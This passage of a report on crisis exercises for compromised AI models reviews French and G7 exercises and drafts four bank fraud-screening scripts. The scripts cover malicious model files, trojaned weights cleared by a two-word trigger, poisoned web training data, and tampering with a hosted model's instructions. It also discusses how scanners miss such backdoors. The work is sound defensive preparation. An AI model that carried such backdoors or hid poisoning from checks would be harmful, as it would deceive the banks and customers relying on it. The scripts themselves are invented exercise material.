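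ANSSI had good reason to let players learn about the poisoned data early, because it wanted AI and security specialists to discuss it with each other. But this spared players the hardest part of a real case, when an organisation doesn't know what is wrong with a model and has to decide whether to keep using it.

### What the French participants concluded

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants thought sending out a corrected version, the usual fix for software flaws, often wouldn't work for models, because an update may break the versions that customers have fine-tuned. They also noted that it can be hard to identify exactly which word, phrase or other input triggers a flaw, which makes it harder to warn customers and fix the problem.

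They discussed three alternatives:

- **Stronger guardrails.** The supplier adds protections around the model to block the attack and leaves most of the model unchanged. This is quick, but a filter needs something to look for, and the participants themselves said the trigger may be unknown.
- **Targeted changes to the weights.** The supplier sends customers a small correction with instructions for applying it. TrojAI's poor repair results give little reason to rely on this for a backdoor.
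- **A temporary replacement.** The supplier swaps in a corrected version of the base model, if it has one.

The last option is the surest of the three, but the story shows that if a poisoned dataset has affected two of a supplier's models, a third may have the same flaw.

When asked what they would do first, many participants said they would disconnect the affected system from the internet but leave the power on. Disconnecting it would stop stolen data from leaving, and leaving the power on would preserve evidence, including models altered only in memory by attacks like Sleepy Pickle. Customers of a hosted service would have to rely on the provider to preserve the altered system.

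Participants also thought it would be harder than usual to distinguish an attack from a malfunction. They wanted teams that included lawyers and business staff as well as engineers. For critical work, they recommended keeping a manual procedure ready and limiting what an AI system can decide by itself. With such a limit, a person checking the cameras could have prevented the evacuation in the story. The limit would have helped NovaTrade less, because its problem was stolen data.

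The summary contradicts itself on whether organisations need to rethink their crisis plans. It first says the plans need a significant overhaul, then concludes that organisations can keep them and should add AI to them. The second answer seems more reasonable because most of the measures participants described, such as isolating systems and preserving evidence, are already standard. The contradiction may reflect different views in different cells.

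### Opinions and measured performance

These conclusions are all opinions. ANSSI says the recommendations summarise the discussions and do not commit the participants or organisers to anything. The guiding questions were about what participants' organisations would do, so a participant could promise to isolate a system without finding out how long that takes or who has the authority to order it.

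The published figures cover the event's size and the attention it received, including 57 press articles. They don't include how many cells suspected the video model before 4:25 pm, or how many connected it to Alfred. This would have been hard to measure anyway, because players got the explanation at a scripted time whether or not they had worked it out.

The conclusions are still useful as informed judgement. Specialists from 70 companies worried that updates would break fine-tuned models, which is a reason to look for the problem but doesn't show how often it happens. The exercise also doesn't show that participants would handle a real compromise better, since that would require testing them again later or comparing them with people who had not taken part.

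### REMPAR25 and the problem of many victims

ANSSI's much larger exercise of 18 September 2025, REMPAR25, had no compromised AI model, but it did have many organisations dealing with the same failure on the same day, which the AI exercises lacked. ANSSI's *REMPAR25* (2025) reports more than 5,000 participants from 1,000 organisations at 16 sites across France and its overseas territories. An earlier edition in 2022 drew just over 200 people. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) puts the number of organisations at 1,263. The agency's director, Vincent Strubel, called that unprecedented but still modest for the whole country.

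*The REMPAR25 cybersecurity exercise* (2025) is a participant's account by Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet addresses. In the scenario, attackers alter a common security program that runs on every machine in an organisation, and automatic updates spread the altered version. On a chosen day, the program shuts down other software and steals data. Afnic compares this with the CrowdStrike outage.

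Some organisations played in their own offices, while others sent people to join a fictional crisis team at one of the sites. Players received short messages throughout the day. In these, a manager complained that nobody could work and that a job interview was due at 10:30, another employee wanted to buy a new computer at the supermarket, and an attacker posing as a security company asked for access to the data centre. ANSSI also built a fake news site, a fake television channel and a working social network where players could post replies.

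One message showed players a ransom demand with a running count of 58 other victims who had paid. This put each organisation under pressure from what others were apparently doing, which is hard to recreate in an exercise about a single company.

ANSSI said the scenario proved that heavy reliance on one digital tool creates excessive dependence, but the exercise can't prove this because the organisers had written that dependence into the story. It does show that an agency can run one script across a thousand organisations at once and let each adapt it. Some replaced the unnamed security program with one they used.

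Afnic acknowledges that nobody released real malicious software or switched off real services, so players had to pretend that their usual tools were missing. In a real attack, people may not even be able to find a colleague's phone number. Observers took notes, and in November the organisations were still checking which messages players had ignored or taken too seriously. Those notes could show how well players performed, but Afnic's article doesn't include any results from them. ANSSI promised to publish the lessons, including how well the country could cope with such a crisis.

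The altered software in REMPAR25 was also much easier to notice than most compromised models would be. Programs stopped working and a countdown appeared on screens, so players knew from the start that something was wrong. They practised continuing without a tool, but didn't have to decide whether a tool that still seemed to work had been giving them wrong answers for months.

### What the financial sector planned in 2026

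Sellers (2026) reported in October, in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, that G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Sellers compared the planned scenarios with the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

This suggests that the main subject is attackers who use AI to break into banks. Such an exercise would test the banks' defences and ability to recover, but not necessarily what they do when their own model gives misleading output. It could test both if the attackers in the scenario tampered with a model that the banks shared.

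Two other reports from the same month describe more general concern and preparation, but neither is evidence that a bank has rehearsed a compromised model. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reported that the largest US banks were preparing for worst-case scenarios as well as trying to prevent them.

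The Bank of England's 2026 stress test is closer to the compromise of a shared model in one way, because many firms lose the same outside suppliers, but those firms will probably know that a service has failed.

The closest match to a compromise at many banks is a scenario from Forum InCyber (2024), a European cybersecurity event. In the scenario, set in 2030, backdoored AI trading systems at several financial institutions crash the markets before anyone can step in. In the version that ends well, an emergency switch suspends trading, investigators can examine the AI systems afterwards, and the institutions' security teams quickly warn others. The scenario was a discussion prompt rather than a supervisor's exercise, so it provides ideas for a script but no evidence about how banks would perform.

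The type of model mattered in a different set of European exercises. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks and whose developer a government has backed and funded. In the second round, the organisers added an open-weight competitor with the same abilities and few safety restrictions, and the government lost the influence it had in the first round.

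Those sessions were about misuse of a working model, but one difficulty could also arise after a compromise. Participants saw that acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. A financial supervisor that had encouraged banks to use a particular provider might hesitate to act against it for the same reason.

### What the designs left out

This table compares the four scripts that involve a compromise:

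| Script | What the attacker compromised | Who was affected in the story | First obvious sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US exercise | A public dataset and a downloaded model | One organisation | More phishing |
| ANSSI, February 2025 | A supplier's training data | Several customers of one supplier | An alert about Alfred, then false alarms at the airport |
| REMPAR25 | Ordinary security software | A large number of organisations at once | Programs stopped working |
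| Forum InCyber | AI trading systems | Several financial institutions | A market crash |

None of these scripts covers provider-side tampering with a live hosted service. ANSSI's script put an attacker inside the supplier, but the attacker poisoned training data instead of changing a system prompt or redirecting requests. Players never had to ask a provider to save an altered version before restoring the old one.

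The players also had no reason to doubt the supplier's account, because NeuralForge gives its customers a correct and fairly complete explanation within a day. xAI was much less forthcoming after the Grok prompt change. Players who have practised only with a supplier like NeuralForge may wait for an explanation that their own supplier never provides.

The AI exercises did little to test how several firms would cope together. In the French scenario, the stolen data affects many companies, but players concentrate on one trading firm and then on the airport. ANSSI's script has one sequence of injects, without separate information for different cells, so players could discuss how firms should share warnings, but no cell had a clue that another needed. Players also didn't have to compete for the supplier's attention, as forty banks might if they all called the same provider at once.

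The French script ends soon after NeuralForge explains the cause, so players don't have to find and test a replacement model, decide when to resume automated camera monitoring, or review what the old model missed. If the attacker had trained that model to ignore armed people when the symbol appeared, there would have been no false alarm or evacuation, and the airport would have had to search months of recordings to find out who had got through.

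## How should each compromise be written into a sector exercise?

These four scripts reuse the forty banks that each screen 100,000 payments a day for fraud. Twenty-four banks use one hosted model, ten use a published open-weight model and six use fine-tuned versions of that open-weight model. Every script has the same players, the same length of play and the same gang trying to get stolen money past the fraud checks. Only the vector changes, which alters the clues, the timing and the number of banks affected, so organisers can compare how players cope with each vector.

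Forty teams would be too many for one discussion, and *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, advises keeping a tabletop exercise small. Ten teams can represent the banks: six use the hosted model, two run the published open-weight model and two have fine-tuned it. An eleventh team plays the financial supervisor, and a twelfth plays the sector's information-sharing group, through which banks exchange warnings. The organisers speak for everyone else, including the other thirty banks, the hosted model's provider and the open-weight model's developer.

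Play stops when the teams meet the script's ending condition or after two and a half hours, whichever comes first. Organisers will need more detail than the tables here give. The State of Massachusetts' *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* is a useful template, with spaces for the expected and actual time of each inject, who delivers it and what the players should do.

### Malicious code: an alert at three banks

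Nine days before play starts, analysts at three banks downloaded and tried a supposedly faster version of the open-weight model from an unfamiliar account on a model hub. Code in the file copied the passwords and access keys on their computers. The model's answers are sound. One bank uses the hosted model for its payments, so its official list of AI systems doesn't mention downloaded models. At another, a stolen key opens a server that releases payments. Only the organisers know all this.

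| Time of play | Time in the story | What players learn | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Day 1, 9 am | An analyst's computer has been contacting an unfamiliar address | Security staff at the three banks |
| 0:30 | Day 1, noon | A file scanner flags the new model, but also two models that the bank has used for a year without trouble | The same staff |
| 0:55 | Day 1, 3 pm | The analyst's login also works on the server that runs live fraud screening | Heads of payments at the three banks |
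| 1:25 | Day 2, 9 am | The hub has removed the malicious model and published its hash, but can't say who downloaded it | All ten banks |
| 1:55 | Day 2, 2 pm | Someone has used a stolen key to enter the payment server | The bank that held the key |

The three banks have to decide which machines to isolate. Disconnecting the analyst's computer is easy, but disconnecting the screening server would leave the bank without fraud checks for the rest of the day, and nobody yet knows whether the intruder has reached the server.

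Teams can restrict a system's connections without shutting it down completely. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) describes several ways for a financial firm to cut its links with a compromised partner. The firm can switch off the systems that exchange data, withdraw the partner's access or stop traffic in only one direction. Within its own network, a bank could similarly block the screening server's connections to the internet while still letting payments reach it.

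The last inject depends on what the players have done. If the bank has already cancelled the stolen key, the organisers should report a failed login instead, so players can see that acting early helped.

Play ends when the three banks have decided what to do about each machine and replaced the stolen credentials, and all ten teams have told the sharing group whether they have the file.

### Trojaned weights: a warning that nobody can confirm

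Six months before play starts, an employee of the open-weight model's developer alters its weights just before release. The altered model clears any payment that carries a certain two-word reference, however suspicious the payment looks. The reference works at all ten banks that run the published model and at four of the six that fine-tuned it, and the gang uses it about once a day at each of these banks.

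| Time of play | Time in the story | What players learn | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Day 1 | An outside researcher thinks there is an even chance that the model contains a backdoor, but doesn't know the trigger | Security staff at two of the banks that use the model |
| 0:30 | Day 2 | The model is as accurate as ever on 10,000 old payments | All four teams that use the model |
| 1:00 | Day 4 | One scanner finds nothing, while another flags a phrase that also confuses models known to be sound | The same four teams |
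| 1:30 | Day 9 | Four stolen payments that the model cleared had the same two-word reference | Fraud staff at one bank |
| 2:00 | Day 10 | The developer has found no sign of tampering | All four teams |

The first two teams must decide whether to pass on a warning that may be wrong. All four teams must then decide whether to suspend a model that passes every test.

A simple calculation can help them explain their choice. If p is the chance that the model contains a working backdoor, L is what the backdoor would cost each day and C is the daily cost of working without the model, suspending it makes sense when p × L exceeds C. Suppose the gang would steal £50,000 a day and the fallback would cost £40,000 a day. At even odds the expected loss is £25,000 a day, so the bank would keep the model and suspend it only if the chance rose above 80%. But the gang may hear about the warning and use the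 trigger more often while it still can, which would raise L and justify suspending the model sooner.

After the inject on day 9, teams can test the model by adding the two-word reference to old fraudulent payments. The organisers report that the model now clears these payments, or that it still blocks them if the bank's fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Teams can run this test only if the bank that found the reference shares it.

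Play ends when each of the four teams has decided whether to suspend the model and has recorded both its reasons and what evidence would change its mind. The organisers shouldn't wait for someone to confirm the backdoor, because in a real case that might never happen.

### Poisoned data: small errors in two different models

Both developers trained their models on the same public web archive. The gang had planted pages there describing rental deposits paid into new accounts as low-risk. For ninety days, both models have cleared too many of these payments. Each bank's model now makes about 1,100 mistakes a day instead of the usual 1,000.

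| Time of play | Time in the story | What players learn | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Day 1 | Mistakes are up by about a tenth, with twenty examples attached | Fraud managers at all ten banks, each with different examples |
| 0:30 | Day 8 | The provider has found no intrusion, and the open-weight file matches its developer's hash | The banks that use each model |
| 1:00 | Day 15 | A consultant recommends switching to the other model | All ten banks |
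| 1:30 | Day 22 | Two fraud managers discover over lunch that rental deposits keep appearing in both their reports | One bank from each model, but only if nobody has compared examples yet |
| 2:00 | Day 30 | One developer has found the planted pages and doesn't know who else collected them | The sharing group |

The main question is who can see the pattern. Suppose rental deposits normally account for 1% of mistakes and now account for 10%. Each team's twenty examples would include about two rental deposits, which looks unremarkable because a bank that sorts its payments into fifty kinds will nearly always find two of the same kind among twenty. If the ten teams combined their examples, about twenty of the 200 would be rental deposits, compared with the two they would normally expect.

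The sharing group or the supervisor could combine them, but only if the banks send them in. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) suggests that firms and authorities agree thresholds for starting a joint response, and notes that such arrangements typically cover rather severe incidents. None of the ten banks has had a severe incident, so each could follow its rules and report nothing. The teams therefore have to decide whether to share information below the threshold. The guidance also recommends ways to share anonymously where appropriate, which could help if banks don't want rivals to see their fraud losses.

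Both messages on day 8 are true, but neither rules out poisoned training data. If the data is poisoned, a bank that follows the consultant's advice on day 15 would get a replacement with the same fault.

Play ends when someone has told both developers that their models share the error and each bank has chosen a fallback that relies on neither model.

### Hosted tampering: strange answers and no explanation

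At 7 am, someone used a stolen staff account to add a paragraph to the provider's instructions for the hosted model. The model now blocks many ordinary wage payments and gives strange reasons. This keeps the banks' fraud staff busy while the gang moves its money. About one payment in twenty goes wrong at each of the twenty-four banks that use the service.

| Time of play | Time in the story | What players learn | Who receives it |
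|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 9 am | Customers complain that the bank has blocked their wages for reasons that make no sense | Customer service at the six banks that use the hosted model |
| 0:25 | 9:45 am | The provider's status page shows normal service | The same six banks |
| 0:50 | 11 am | A rumour online claims that AI has failed at every bank | All ten banks |
| 1:20 | 12:30 pm | The provider is investigating but gives no cause and no expected time of repair | The six banks |
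| 1:50 | 3 pm | The provider has restored an earlier version but doesn't explain what happened or when it began | The six banks |

The six teams have to decide whether to stop sending payments to the service before anyone has explained the fault, then whether to trust the restored version. The other four teams use an open-weight model that is working properly, but the rumour gives them a reason to switch it off.

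The organisers need to plan what the provider will leave out. The G7 Cyber Expert Group lists the minimum information that a compromised firm may want to give its clients, including when the incident occurred, how it was found, what the firm has done and what work remains. The organisers can put each fact on a separate card and hand it over only when a team asks for it. One card could be wrong. For example, the provider might put the start at 8:15 am when two banks have records of strange answers from 7:10 am. The teams could discover the mistake by comparing their records.

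If nobody has asked the provider by 3 pm to save the altered instructions, the organisers should tell the teams that the provider has overwritten them.

Play ends when each of the six teams has written down its conditions for using the service again and judged whether the provider's statement meets them.

### How to fit months into an afternoon

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), says that tabletop exercises take place at a simulated time, whereas functional exercises run in real time. All four scripts work best as tabletops because organisers can then skip the weeks when nothing happens.

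The players' papers can cover the months before the first inject, so that players search that period for evidence instead of playing through it. For the trojaned weights script, each team could get six months of error totals, a sample of past payments and a record of when each model version went into use.

It's better to stop the story's clock while the teams talk, then announce a jump to the next date, than to run the story at a constant high speed. The trojaned weights script fits about ten days into two and a half hours, or 96 times real speed, so at a constant speed a fifteen-minute discussion would take up a day of the story.

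Investigations should still take time in the story. If a scan takes two days, a team that orders one on day 2 should get the result at the first inject on or after day 4. Otherwise players can order every test at once and never have to make decisions while waiting for results. After each jump, the organisers should also announce the losses from the delay. Between day 4 and day 9, for example, each bank with a working backdoor would have cleared another five stolen payments.

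Organisers shouldn't convert playing time into real time when they report results. If a team takes twenty minutes to search its records, multiplying by 96 would give 32 hours, but that figure wouldn't show how long the search would take at a real bank. A tabletop also can't measure how long staff would take to notice a quiet compromise, because players arrive expecting something to go wrong.

### How to script false alarms and inconclusive scans

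Players will ask for tests that the script doesn't mention, so organisers should prepare results for the likely ones. Two banks that scan identical files with the same tool and settings should normally get the same result, because players would take a difference as a clue. Banks with fine-tuned versions of the model can get different results.

The error rates from published research can help organisers write believable results. The Microsoft scanner's results suggest a detection rate of 88% and, at worst, a false alarm rate of about 20%. If a team starts with the researcher's even odds, a positive scan with those rates would raise the chance of a backdoor to:

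(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 81%

A clean scan would lower it to about 13%, or only to about 38% if the scanner misses half of all backdoors of that type. A backdoor that clears payments is different from the ones in Microsoft's main test, so the higher figure may be more realistic. Organisers could give the teams the scanner's record along with its result and see whether they ask how often it is wrong.

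Each script should also include at least one fault with an innocent cause. In the poisoned data script, one bank's mistakes could rise partly because it has started serving a new type of customer. In the hosted tampering script, routine maintenance could slow payments at a bank that uses the open-weight model. The innocent fault should come at a different point each time, or players will learn to ignore the second inject.

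Players need to know what is normal before they can recognise a false alarm. Kick warns that many organisations don't know their own baseline, and that players may rely too heavily on what a tool reports because they don't understand the data behind it. Before play, each team should get a sheet describing an ordinary month, including the model's usual mistakes and its scanners' past false alarms.

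Some teams will settle on the wrong explanation. The G7's *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) recommends preparing extra injects to bring players back on course, and deciding in advance how far they may stray. These scripts should let a wrong theory last for at least one jump in time, so that the team sees its consequences. If an organiser corrects every mistake immediately, players will watch the organiser's reactions instead of the evidence.

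### Why players shouldn't know the vector

In a real case, a team with trojaned weights would have to find the cause first. A team that already knows the cause won't waste time searching for an intruder or waiting for the hosted provider. The G7 tells assessors to check whether participants "accurately judged the issue at hand", and they can't check that if the organisers have already told participants what the issue is.

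The usual exercise documents allow for this. The State of Oregon's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* has an appendix for the "ground truth", which gives everyone running the exercise the same understanding of what has happened. The *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook* (2013) from NASEMSO, an association of US emergency medical officials, says that players should not be given this kind of handbook.

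The main argument for telling players which vector to expect is that people who have never heard of a backdoor in a model may spend the whole session confused. A short briefing on all four vectors a week before the exercise would solve this without revealing which one will be used. The briefing should also cover ordinary faults, since players might otherwise assume that every problem is an attack.

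Players may guess the vector from the exercise's name, a file title or the sudden arrival of a specialist in training data. If the same teams play all four scripts, they can also work out the last one by elimination. To prevent this, organisers could tell them that a vector may appear twice and that one session may contain no compromise.

### Why the evidence should be simulated

None of the scripts needs a malicious file, because players can make all their decisions from printed scan results, invented logs and mock notices from a hub. Kick suggests handing out a paper card when a live attack fails to produce the intended event. A tabletop exercise can use cards for every event.

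Even a harmless model with a planted backdoor would be a bad prop, because someone could copy it to a work computer and later mistake it for a normal model. The scripts should use invented names for the model, the provider and the hub, since a realistic notice about a real company could start a rumour if a player forwarded it.

The G7 recommends clearly labelling every exercise message and ensuring players can leave to deal with a real event. If players decide to suspend a model, they should record the decision on paper and leave the bank's real systems alone. They also need a telephone number to check whether an alert is part of the exercise, since a real attack could begin the same afternoon.

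### What a bank's inventory has to contain

In every script, a bank has to work out whether it is exposed, and the information it needs depends on the type of warning. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's minimum contents for an AI ingredient list cover much, but not all, of this information.

| Script | What the warning identifies | G7 entries that help | What the bank should add |
|---|---|---|---|
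| Malicious code | A file's hash | The model's hash and the method used to calculate it | Models that staff have only tried out, and the computers that loaded them |
| Trojaned weights | A model and version | The model's name, identifier, version and lineage | The dates when each version screened live payments |
| Poisoned data | A dataset or web archive | The dataset's name, identifier, origin and hash | Someone at the supplier who can search the training data |
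| Hosted tampering | A service and a period of time | The external services that the system uses | The account and endpoint, any companies in between, and saved requests and replies |

The lineage entry matters most for the six banks with fine-tuned models. The G7 list includes lineage in the general description of a model, together with its abilities and limitations, but a bank that wants to search forty systems in an hour should store lineage in a separate field.

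For a hosted model, the hash will usually be missing. The G7 guidance tells whoever writes the list to mark the hash "unknown" if they can't access the file.

The dataset entries may also be too general. They cover how the developer collected the data, with web crawling as one of the examples. A supplier could truthfully enter "web crawl" without telling a bank whether the crawl included the poisoned pages, so the bank also needs someone it can call.

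The list has no separate entries for the system prompt or the chat template. Its entry for hashes can cover other files related to the model, so a bank could record a template's hash there. The list also has entries for hardware and the software that runs the model, which would help if a backdoor worked only on certain machines.

The G7 group considered adding an entry for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. A bank should add one, because during an exercise it needs to know quickly which models only advise staff and which can block a payment without staff approval.

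The bank should also keep old versions of its model list, because if the gang altered a model six months ago, the bank needs to know what it was running then. It needs an ordinary software list too, because the G7's AI entries add to the standard ones, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA as already advising in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and the data behind them.

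ANSSI expects a list for AI to shorten the response to security breaches. An exercise could test this by giving full lists to half the banks and only model names to the rest, then comparing how long each group takes to find out whether it is exposed. Ten teams would be too few for a firm answer, but if the full lists saved no time, organisers would have good reason to ask why.

### How to measure performance

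**Time to identify exposed firms** runs from the first inject until the sharing group has a correct list. The organisers can answer for the thirty banks that have no team. The correct list has three banks for malicious code, sixteen for trojaned weights, forty for poisoned data and twenty-four for hosted tampering. Observers should also count the banks the group lists by mistake. If the group responded to the malicious code by listing all forty banks, it would include every exposed bank, but only 7.5% of its list would be correct.

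**Correct diagnosis** is harder to score, because a lucky guess can look like good judgement. After each inject, every team could divide 100% among the four vectors and an ordinary fault. The organisers can then calculate a Brier score, a common measure of forecasts:

score = sum of (probability given − actual result)²

The actual result is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. A team that gives every cause 20% scores 0.80. One that gives the true cause 70% and another cause 30% scores 0.18, and one that is certain of a wrong cause scores 2. The scores would also show which inject changed people's minds.

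**Unnecessary shutdowns** are the hours in the story that a bank keeps a sound model switched off. Observers should judge the decision on what the team knew at the time. In the trojaned weights script, fine-tuning has removed the backdoor at two banks, but they could still sensibly suspend the model until they have tested for it. Switching off the open-weight model because of an online rumour would be much harder to defend.

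**The quality of the fallback** depends partly on how much work it can handle. Suppose one employee can check one payment a minute for seven hours a day. A bank would need about 238 employees to check 100,000 payments a day. With thirty, it could check 12,600, so it would have to decide which to check and whether to delay the rest or let them through. Observers should ask how long the bank could continue and whether the fallback depends on the same model, provider or training data.

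**Evidence required before restoring the model** is worth recording before the provider or developer offers a repair, since a tired team may accept whatever it gets. The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests that a compromised firm give its clients a statement signed by the person accountable for its security. The firm and its clients would then exchange low-value test transactions and return to normal in stages, with extra monitoring. The group also says clients' procedures may allow them to challenge the statement. A provider with twenty-four customers would have to satisfy all of them. SIFMA and FSSCC's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) likewise warns that a compromised firm may have to reassure dozens of partners.

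The G7 guidance covers firms recovering from cyber incidents in general, and its tests could easily miss a fault in a model. If a backdoor affects one payment in 100,000, a batch of 500 ordinary test payments has only about a 0.5% chance of including one. The evidence should therefore match the vector:

- After malicious code, the bank needs rebuilt machines, new credentials and a clean copy of the model.
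- After trojaned weights, it needs a replacement that doesn't descend from the altered model, tested with the trigger if anyone has found it.
- After data poisoning, it needs to know which documents the developer removed and how the retrained model handles rental deposits.
- After hosted tampering, it needs the start and end times, a saved copy of the altered instructions and tests sent from its own account.

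Observers should also note who makes each decision. According to the same guidance, security staff may cut a connection in an emergency, but the business managers responsible for the service would usually decide when to restore it. In the hosted tampering script, a team might find that nobody in the room can approve cutting the connection or restoring it.

The scores are for finding weaknesses, so organisers shouldn't publish a ranking of banks. The G7 warns against encouraging participants to play for high marks, because they may then hide or repair problems that the exercise should reveal. It also advises organisers to consider not fixing gaps they find while writing the scenario. If a bank's contact list is out of date, for example, the organisers could let its team discover that when it tries to call the provider.

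### What four scripts cost, and which two to choose

Kick estimates that a tabletop exercise takes one to two months to plan and one to three days to run. Planning takes three to six months if the exercise includes some live activity, such as harmless probes of real systems, and six to twelve months if it is fully live. These estimates are from 2014 and predate exercises about AI models, but they suggest that four tabletop scripts are feasible if they share a sector, roles and inventories.

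Players' time may be the larger burden. With twelve teams of six, each script would take 252 player-hours, including an hour of discussion afterwards, so two scripts would take 504 and all four would take 1,008. All four would fit into two days at two scripts a day. Each script also needs its own test results and false alarms, and the organisers have to check that none of these contradict the hidden facts.

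If only two scripts are possible, trojaned weights and hosted tampering are the best choice for most sectors. Trojaned weights affect sixteen of the forty banks, and hosted tampering affects the other twenty-four. The two scripts also require very different decisions. With trojaned weights, the banks have a file to test and plenty of time, but may never be certain. With hosted tampering, they know within minutes that something is wrong, but have nothing to inspect and must rely on the provider.

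This leaves out malicious code, although it is the vector with the most real cases, because much of the response is already familiar. Isolating computers, replacing passwords and tracing an intruder are standard parts of a cyber exercise, so many banks will already have practised them. Finding out who has the file is new. Organisers could test that in a separate one-hour drill by adding a made-up hash to a few banks' lists, then sending it to every bank and asking whether it matches anything on the bank's list.

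Leaving out the poisoned-data script loses more, because no other script teaches players that a replacement model can have the same fault. Supervisors and sharing groups should consider using this script instead of the one on trojaned weights, since they may be the only ones able to see a pattern across many banks. Neither vector has a documented real case, so the reason to play either script is to practise the decision it requires.

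Organisers should also consider what a sector has rehearsed recently. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that a UK industry group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider in October 2026, and that financial authorities planned a December exercise on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test. The article doesn't mention a compromised model in any of these. UK banks that took part in October have practised losing a supplier, so hosted tampering would add a harder case, in which the supplier still responds but some of its answers are wrong.
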